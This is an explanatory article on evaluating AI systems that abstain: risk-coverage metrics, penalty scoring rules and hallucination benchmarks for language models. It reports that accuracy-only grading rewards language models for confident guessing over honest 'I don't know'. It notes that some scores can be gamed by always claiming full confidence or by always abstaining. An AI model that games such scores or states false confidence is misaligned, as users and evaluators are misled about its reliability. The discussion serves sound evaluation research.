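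*Selective prediction* means answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces this curve to work El-Yaniv published in 2010. In localisation, any location returned for an input that lacks the target is a wrong answer.

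At a threshold of 0.9, the system in the example answers only screen A, so its coverage is 1/5, or 20%, and its selective risk is 0. At a threshold of 0.5, it answers screens A to D and gets B and C wrong, so its coverage is 4/5, or 80%, and its selective risk is 2/4, or 50%.

To compare systems across all thresholds, researchers most often use the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), where lower is better. It can be calculated by adding the answers one at a time in order of confidence and averaging the selective risk at each step. For the five screens this gives

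(0 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/2 + 3/5) / 5 = 0.45

Traub, Bungert and colleagues show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives far too much weight to the few errors with the highest confidence. This happens because selective risk at the start of the curve is averaged over only a few answers. If the most confident answer is wrong, selective risk starts at 100% and is still 50% after two answers and 33% after three, even if every other answer is right.

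If a system gives 1,000 answers and one is wrong, moving the wrong answer from tenth to first in order of confidence raises AURC about four times as much as moving it from 1,000th to 500th. Yet the second move is a much greater failure of the confidence score, because the error is then accepted at hundreds more thresholds.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with *generalised risk*, the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer. It equals coverage times selective risk. On the five screens it is 0 at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% at a threshold of 0.5. The *area under the generalised risk coverage curve* (AUGRC) averages it over all levels of coverage:

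AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the share of right answers when the system answers everything, and AUROC_f is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. In the example, acc is 2/5 and AUROC_f is 4/6, so AUGRC is 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. This means that 26% of inputs receive a wrong answer, on average over all coverage levels. Raising either acc or AUROC_f lowers AUGRC.

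AURC lacks this property, which affects real comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues compared two methods that classify images and give confidence scores. One was more accurate and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the other had a better AURC. A handful of the more accurate method's 446 errors had very high confidence, and most of those photographs were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods on five of six datasets.

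These experiments concern classification, where every input has a right answer. When some inputs contain no target, AUGRC depends on prevalence. Even a system that locates every target and is less confident on every target-absent input than on any target-present one has an AUGRC of ½ (1 − π)², which is 0.08 for the five screens. AUGRC values are therefore comparable only between systems tested on the same mix of target-present and target-absent inputs.

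Systems with equal selective risk can also abstain on very different inputs. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained systems to decide from simulated videos whether two tiny membrane sacs are connected. Some of the videos don't show enough to tell. At 80% coverage, two of the systems had nearly the same selective risk, but the share of abstentions that fell on the undecidable videos was 28 percentage points higher for one than for the other. If abstention is supposed to mean "I cannot tell", researchers need to check directly whether systems abstain on the undecidable inputs.

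### Why one curve cannot replace the other

Some researchers draw a risk-coverage curve using only target-present inputs. In the example, this leaves screens A, B and D, and the selective risk is 0, 1/2 and 1/3 as the system answers one, two and then all three. If the system had given the target-absent screens C and E confidences of 0.99 and 0.95, this curve would stay the same, but the LROC area would fall from 0.5 to 0 because every false alarm would have higher confidence than every right answer.

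*PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two abilities separately. Its system divides a photograph into 196 patches and estimates the evidence for and against each patch belonging to the described object. It derives two scores from these estimates. Low evidence across the selected patches means the location is doubtful, while low evidence on every patch means the object is probably absent.

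They tested the location score only on phrases that match something. On the part of gRefCOCO that shows people, the average overlap between the selected patches and the true ones was about 62%. It rose to about 75% when the system withheld the half of its answers with the least evidence. This test is useful to someone who knows the object is there, but it doesn't measure how often the system selects patches when the object is absent.

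Nautiyal and colleagues used the absence score to separate phrases that had a match from those that didn't. Its AUROC was 0.849 for people and 0.813 for objects. Using separate data, they chose a threshold that kept at least 90% of the matching phrases, then applied it unchanged to the test images. On the people images, the system kept 92.8% of the matching phrases and rejected 65.7% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of about 79%.

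That figure covers detection only. The highest-scoring patch lay inside the object for 85.5% of the matching phrases, so the system both kept the phrase and pointed to the right place for 78% to 85.5% of them. Its located balanced accuracy is therefore between about 72% and 76%.

PROVE's training pushes the evidence on every patch towards zero when the phrase matches nothing. Removing this step lowered the AUROC for absence from 0.83 to 0.56 on the people images and balanced accuracy to 50%, but slightly improved the location scores. A test that used only matching phrases would therefore have ranked this version higher, even though it could barely recognise absence.

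AUROC can refer to different comparisons. In *PROVE* it compares target-present with target-absent inputs, while in *SafeGround*, the study of screen clicks, it compares right clicks with wrong ones. On the five screens, the first AUROC is 0.83 and the second is 0.67.

### Counting right answers that the system withholds

Raising the threshold removes right answers as well as wrong ones. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization*. Their system marks the point in a surgical video frame where the surgeon is working, which could help steer the camera. They used 5,000 frames from 50 operations. Annotators had marked no point in 1,453 of the frames, either because there was none or its position was ambiguous. An answer was right if it fell within about 220 pixels of the marked point, or 10% of the image diagonal.

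For every 100 frames, let G be the number of right locations that the system finds before it decides which to report. Y is the number of these that it reports, and M is the number that it withholds, so

G = Y + M

The system finds two correct locations across the five screens. It reports only one of them at a threshold of 0.9, but both at 0.5.

Xue and colleagues compared a baseline locator with an improved one, and also compared two ways of choosing which 80% of the answers to report. One way is to report the answers with the lowest *entropy*, which measures how widely the locator's estimate spreads over the image. The other is to use a small model trained to predict whether an answer is right.

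| Locator and selection | Found (G) | Reported (Y) | Withheld (M) | Selective risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, entropy | 46.58 | 43.50 | 3.08 | 45.63 |
| Improved, entropy | 49.07 | 42.92 | 6.15 | 46.35 |
| Baseline, trained model | 46.58 | 44.20 | 2.38 | 44.75 |
| Improved, trained model | 49.07 | 46.08 | 2.99 | 42.40 |

The improved locator found about 2.5 more right locations per 100 frames. With entropy, the system withheld about three more right locations, so the user received no benefit. With the trained model, most of the improvement reached the user, a gain of 1.88 right answers (95% interval 0.94 to 2.79). Selective risk alone would show that the improved locator did no better under entropy, but not whether the locator or the selection was the cause.

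The high risks partly reflect the fixed quota. Only 71% of the frames have a marked point, so a system that must report a location on 80% of all frames will give at least 9 false locations per 100. Even a perfect locator with perfect confidence scores would have a selective risk of at least 11%.

Selective risk also combines false locations on target-absent frames with misplaced locations on target-present frames. With the improved locator, replacing entropy with the trained model reduced false locations by 4.63 per 100 frames but added 1.47 misplaced ones. A user who considers misplaced locations much worse than false ones might still prefer entropy.

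### Systems without a usable confidence score

All of these curves require a confidence score, which the usual models for predicting screen clicks don't supply. *SafeGround* therefore runs such a model ten times on the same request and measures how widely the clicks scatter. Confidence is high when they all land on one button and low when they spread over several.

How well this works depends on the model. Across six models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the AUROC for distinguishing right clicks from wrong ones ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. The component of the score that compares the two most popular places was the most informative one for GTA1, but for GUI-Actor-2VL its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The approach also multiplies the computation required and becomes less informative when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, whether right or wrong.

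*SafeGround* uses the score to limit selective risk. The user sets the largest acceptable share of wrong clicks, and the method uses labelled examples to search for the most permissive threshold that meets this limit with 95% confidence. For GTA1, no threshold met a limit of 42% wrong clicks or any of the stricter limits in the comparison, because too many of its wrong clicks had high confidence.

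Where a limit on wrong clicks was attainable, the system could pass doubtful requests to a stronger model. Alone, Holo1.5-7B was right on 52.4% of requests and Gemini 3 Pro on 53.3%. With a limit of 34% wrong clicks, Holo1.5-7B kept the requests it was confident about and passed the rest to Gemini 3 Pro, and together they were right on 58.7%. A score for Holo1.5-7B alone would not have shown this benefit of abstention.

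The guarantee covers only requests like those in the labelled examples, and every request in ScreenSpot-Pro has a target. Suppose that 10% of a user's requests named a missing button and the model was as confident on these as on the others. A system that had exactly met the 34% limit would then click wrongly on about 41% of the requests it answered. Scattered clicks might reveal some missing buttons, but the benchmark can't show how many.

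### A curve does not fix the threshold

A deployed system needs one threshold, and the area under a curve doesn't supply it. In *One Metric to Measure them All*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) make this criticism of average precision, the usual score for object detectors, which also sums up performance over all confidence thresholds. They show three detectors with the same average precision but quite different weaknesses. They propose instead *LRP Error*, which combines missed objects, false boxes and inaccurate boxes at one threshold, and suggest using the threshold that minimizes it.

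The area can also depend heavily on thresholds that nobody would use. In breast screening, about 5 in 1,000 patients have cancer, and according to the textbook chapter on FROC, radiologists mark something in about 10% of cases. Performance at an FPR of 50% therefore hardly matters, but it contributes as much to the ROC area as performance at 5%. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area over only the relevant part of the curve when that part is known.

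Even a carefully chosen threshold may behave differently on new data. Xue and colleagues set a threshold at which the model reported a location on 80% of the frames in one group of operations, then applied it to others. Average coverage in the new operations was 79%, but coverage of individual operations ranged from 25.5% to 100%. In the operation with the lowest coverage, the camera would have had a position to follow in only about a quarter of the frames.

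PROVE's threshold shifted less. It was meant to keep at least 90% of the matching phrases, but it kept 86.9% on the object images. An AUROC calculated on the same images would not reveal the shortfall, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but could push every input across a fixed threshold.

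## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for saying "I cannot tell"

If the Export button is on the screen, balanced accuracy gives zero both for clicking the wrong button and for returning nothing. An honest "I cannot tell" therefore gets no credit when the target is present, although it spares the user a wrong click. To reward abstaining, a metric has to score it above a wrong answer, either by deducting points for errors or by giving partial credit for abstaining. Most work on such metrics concerns question answering, where every question usually has an answer and the only reason to abstain is doubt.

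### The penalty rule

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the system's best answer is right with probability c, answering earns on average

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L

This is above zero only if c > L / (1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t / (1 − t)

When t = 0, wrong answers have no penalty and the score is plain accuracy. The table gives the penalty for three other thresholds and the average score of an answer at three confidence levels.

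| Threshold t | Penalty L | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The checker described earlier finds the faulty step in 60 of 100 arguments and can only guess on the other 40, getting about 4 right and 36 wrong. Without a penalty, guessing raises its score from 60 to 64. With a penalty, guessing lowers the score to 28 at t = 0.5, −44 at t = 0.75 and −260 at t = 0.9.

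### Exam corrections and Chow's rule

Multiple-choice exams have long used a mild form of this rule. If a question has k options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k. Deducting 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer brings the average score of a blind guess to zero:

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

This is the penalty rule with t = 1/k. With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point and the threshold is 20%. The correction removes the average gain from blind guessing but not from poorly informed guessing. A candidate who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of guessing correctly among the other four, for an average gain of about 0.06 points.

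*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists exams that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The instructions state the penalty, so candidates can work out when to guess.

In pattern recognition, the rule goes back to C. K. Chow. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the idea of using error penalties to control abstention. Chow's 1970 rule is for a machine that can refuse to classify an input. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a refusal, and the machine's best guess is correct with probability c. The expected penalty for classifying is then 1 − c, so the machine should refuse whenever c is below 1 − d. The penalty rule with confidence threshold t is the same, with d = 1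 − t. At t = 0.75, a refusal is a quarter as bad as an error.

Partial credit for abstaining can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. Scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer lead to the same decisions as scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing in question answering

The 2025 preprint, mostly by researchers at OpenAI, and the 2026 version in *Nature* apply this reasoning to language models. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

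Kalai and colleagues explain such errors in two stages. A model first learns to predict text, which alone produces some false statements, even if the training text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But developers judge models by accuracy, which gives no credit for that answer, so guessing is the best policy. Always answering is best on target-present inputs for the same reason.

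"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades conversations on a ten-point scale, where an unhelpful answer such as "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points and a fair answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

They also compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to guess if unsure. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the score with a penalty of 1.

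| | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini has higher accuracy when both models have to guess, so its lower accuracy on the ordinary questions came from abstaining more often, not from lower ability. Most of its abstentions also avoided wrong answers, since the instruction to guess made it answer about 62% more of the questions and only about 9% of those extra answers were right.

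This is strong evidence that accuracy can rank a model that guesses more above a more reliable one. It is weaker evidence about why models guess, because nobody trained the same model under both kinds of grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives.

### Stating the penalty in the question

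Separate tests for false statements already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few of them can outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. They propose changing the main benchmarks instead, by adding an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and gives the penalty t/(1 − t) for a mistake. (The preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. The *Nature* version has the correct value, 3.)

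Each question has to state the penalty for a wrong answer because the right level of caution depends on the use. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses more scores higher when the penalty is low, a model that abstains more scores higher when it is high, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the penalty lets a single model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

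The *Nature* paper tests how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers a SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table compares the scores of four models with and without this check.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy, with check | Penalty 1, unstated | Same, with check | Penalty 1, stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
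| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the developer would include the check, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. Stating the penalty in the question also raises every model's score, by 0.03 to 0.20 without the check and by 0.02 to 0.05 with it, because the models then abstain more.

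Kalai and colleagues report that when the rules are stated, the safeguard improves the score even if errors carry no penalty. But in the no-penalty condition they used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The improvement therefore doesn't come from abstaining, which still lowers accuracy under the dominance proof.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, worse than if they had never answered, even though the questions stated the penalty.

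### Asking for a best guess after each abstention

A penalty score shows whether a model's mixture of answers and abstentions was worthwhile, but not whether it abstained on the right questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, test this directly. A model first answers or abstains. After each abstention, they ask it for its best guess anyway, so that every question ends up with an answer that they can mark as right or wrong. They then calculate two rates:

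- *Error capture* is the share of the wrong answers that the model had withheld at first.
- *Correct-answer retention* is the share of the right answers that it had given at first.

The sum of the two rates minus 1 is Youden's J for the decision to abstain. J is 0 for a model that abstains at random and 1 for a model that withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

I-CALM is a prompt that contains a request for the model to state its confidence, principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and a scoring rule that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 70%. The next table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. All figures except J are percentages.

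| Method | Answered | Wrong among answered | Errors captured | Right answers retained | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97 | 53.3 | 5.0 | 99.4 | 0.04 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0 | 22.0 | 87.7 | 46.8 | 0.35 |
| I-CALM | 56.4 | 35.5 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 0.44 |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4 | 32.3 | 66.0 | 82.2 | 0.48 |

The second method has a lower selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. But the forced guesses show that, under this method, the model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

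Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves J by 28.7% over the confidence threshold, averaged over three models. Most of that gain comes from the small Llama 3 8B, where J rose from 0.28 to 0.49. For GPT-5 mini, the confidence threshold did better than I-CALM.

Their results also raise doubt about whether announcing penalties helps. In one test with GPT-5 mini, they raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 and left the other payoffs unchanged. A model maximizing its expected score would then answer only when it was more than 99.4% confident, yet error capture barely changed, from 48.1% to 47.4%. When they instead offered 40 points for abstaining, more than any answer could earn, the model still gave 67.7% of its right answers at the first stage. It responded to the reward for abstaining, but not in proportion to the reward's size.

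Kalai and colleagues had better results with their four larger models, which in all cases but one abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Scoring with a penalty is still reasonable when a model does not adjust to it, because that model gets a low score, as it should.

### Objections to the penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering. A test with an unstated penalty is closer to ordinary use, and could measure whether a model, without being told, treats a mistake about a lift as worse than one about an acronym. But people would first have to agree on how bad each mistake is, a difficulty that stated penalties avoid. Kalai and colleagues also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, with no place for "I would guess" or a clarifying question.

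Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties depend only on the answer a model gives, not on how it spreads probability across the other options. In his example, two models each give the right option a probability of 40%. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and the second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both would choose the right option and get the same mark.

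Burns proposes a score calculated from the probabilities themselves:

DCS = (probability of the right answer − total probability of wrong answers) × (1 − probability of "I don't know")

The first model gets −0.19 and the second +0.12. All six models that Burns tested scored below zero on half of the 12 existing benchmarks adapted to this score.

The score does distinguish the two models, but it doesn't reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a model's best option has a true chance c of being right, and the model puts probability x on that option and the rest on "I don't know". Its average score is (2c − 1)x². If c is above 0.5, the score is highest at x = 1, and if c is below 0.5, it is highest at x = 0. A model trained to maximise the score would therefore either answer with full confidence or abstain, with the same 50% threshold as under a penalty of 1. The score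 also requires access to a model's probabilities for every option, which many commercial models don't provide. It is more useful for examining a model than for replacing the penalty.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The best-known penalty score in current use is that of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The prompt tells models that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state a number. The main score is

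100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. Partly right answers and abstentions count as zero. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. They reply that no real model comes close to doing so, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

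The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not get right, not the share of its answers that are wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

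In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced a new version without the questions that had become too easy. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in early December, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting had the best main score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The difference between these figures implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model with a low rate usually abstains instead of giving a wrong answer, but it may answer very few questions correctly.

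The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gives more right answers. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every hundred, instead of abstaining. Its 12 wrong answers would then be a share of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The rate also counts towards the firm's overall ranking. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. If the index simply adds the two parts, the extra right answers would lower the model's contribution from about 10.04 points to 10.00. The main score doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 67 to 68.

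### Fixed credit for abstaining

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) gives partial credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. Models judge whether a photograph supports a claim, for example that the text on a sign is readable. They call the claim visibly true or visibly false, or abstain, and state their confidence in each answer. *Confidence-aware accuracy* scores a right answer at its stated confidence, a wrong answer at 0 and an abstention at 0.25. A model that is right with a confidence of 0.85 on one claim, abstains on a second and is wrong on a third scores (0.85 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 = 0.37.

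A wrong answer scores zero at any stated confidence, so a model gains by always claiming to be certain. If it does, answering gives it a better expected score than abstaining whenever its chance of being right is above 25%. But each of the 300 claims in the main test is either true or false, so a model can guess at random and be right 50% of the time, and abstaining never improves its expected score.

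GPT-5 abstained on 78 claims and was right on 85.1% of the rest, the highest share of the nine models. GPT-4o abstained on only 16 and was right on 83.1% of the rest, but its confidence-aware accuracy was higher, at 0.769 compared with 0.622. If GPT-5's 78 abstentions were replaced with coin flips at full confidence, its score would rise to about 0.69. With only two possible answers, credit for abstaining must exceed 0.5 to encourage caution. However, Tripathi's overall score gives a separate 10% weight to whether a model is more confident when it is right, which partly offsets the reward for always claiming certainty.

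### Abstention precision and recall

Another approach treats abstaining as a kind of detection. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One offers the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaces the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so that abstaining is the only correct response. *Abstention precision* is the share of all abstentions that fall on the second version. *Abstention recall* is

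correct abstentions / (correct abstentions + wrong answers on both versions)

This recall counts both the questions without a right option and the wrong answers to questions that have one. The usual definition counts only the questions without a right option, which would make recall equal to specificity. The abstention F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

The table shows three of the eight models and a policy of always abstaining. The shares of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published rates and are approximate. All figures except F1 are percentages.

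| | Abstained, no right option | Abstained, right option offered | Right, right option offered | Wrong, right option offered | Abstention F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 74.1 | 63.0 | 34 | 3 | 0.618 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.9 | 36.1 | 45 | 19 | 0.465 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 2.1 | 0.2 | 57 | 42 | 0.029 |
| Always abstains | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 |

Always abstaining gives 50% precision and 100% recall, and therefore a higher F1 than any model in the study. F1 also ranks ChatGPT Astra far above Claude Fable 5.1, although removing the right option raised their abstention rates by almost the same amount, 11.1 and 10.8 points. That increase is a better measure than F1 of whether a model detects that the right answer is missing.

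In the columns for questions with a right option, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol has the highest accuracy and ChatGPT Astra the lowest. A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer reverses the order, giving ChatGPT Astra about 31 points per 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 about 26 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol about 15. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention on these questions as false, but many of ChatGPT Astra's may have reflected real uncertainty, since nearly all the answers it gave were right. No expert in Arctic science checked the questions, so some of the labels may be wrong.

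### Scoring three outputs

In localisation, a system can express doubt separately from absence if it can output a location, "not here" or "cannot tell". The next table gives the credit for each output under three scores, where L is the penalty t/(1 − t).

| Input | Output | Target-present accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Penalty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | Right location | 1 | 1 | 1 |
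| Target present | Wrong location | 0 | 0 | −L |
| Target present | "Not here" | 0 | 0 | −L |
| Target present | "Cannot tell" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target absent | Any location | Not tested | 0 | −L |
| Target absent | "Not here" | Not tested | 1 | 1 |
| Target absent | "Cannot tell" | Not tested | 1 | 0 |

The penalty rule gives a correct "not here" a full point and counts a false one as an error. This extends the rule beyond question answering, where abstaining always scores zero. If a correct "not here" scored zero, a system would have no reason to learn to recognise absence. Balanced accuracy, as defined earlier, gives full credit for any empty answer on a target-absent input, including "cannot tell". A benchmark with three outputs could withhold that credit from "cannot tell", but a system would then gain nothing by giving that answer.

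Let p again be the probability that the target is present, and q the probability of naming the right location if it is. Naming a location is correct with probability pq, and answering "not here" is correct with probability 1 − p. Under the penalty rule, a system should give whichever answer is more likely to be correct if that answer's probability is above t, and otherwise say "cannot tell".

The 200 screens used earlier to illustrate balanced accuracy, with q = 0.8, show the difference.

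| Chance that the button is present | Location right | "Not here" right | Best output, t = 0.5 | Best output, t = 0.75 or 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.10 | Location | "Cannot tell" |
| 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | "Cannot tell" | "Cannot tell" |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.95 | "Not here" | "Not here" |

Clicking on the 40 screens in the middle group raises balanced accuracy, as shown earlier, but lowers the score when each wrong click has a penalty of 1. On average, it gives 19.2 right clicks and 20.8 wrong ones, so it scores 1.6 points less than saying "cannot tell".
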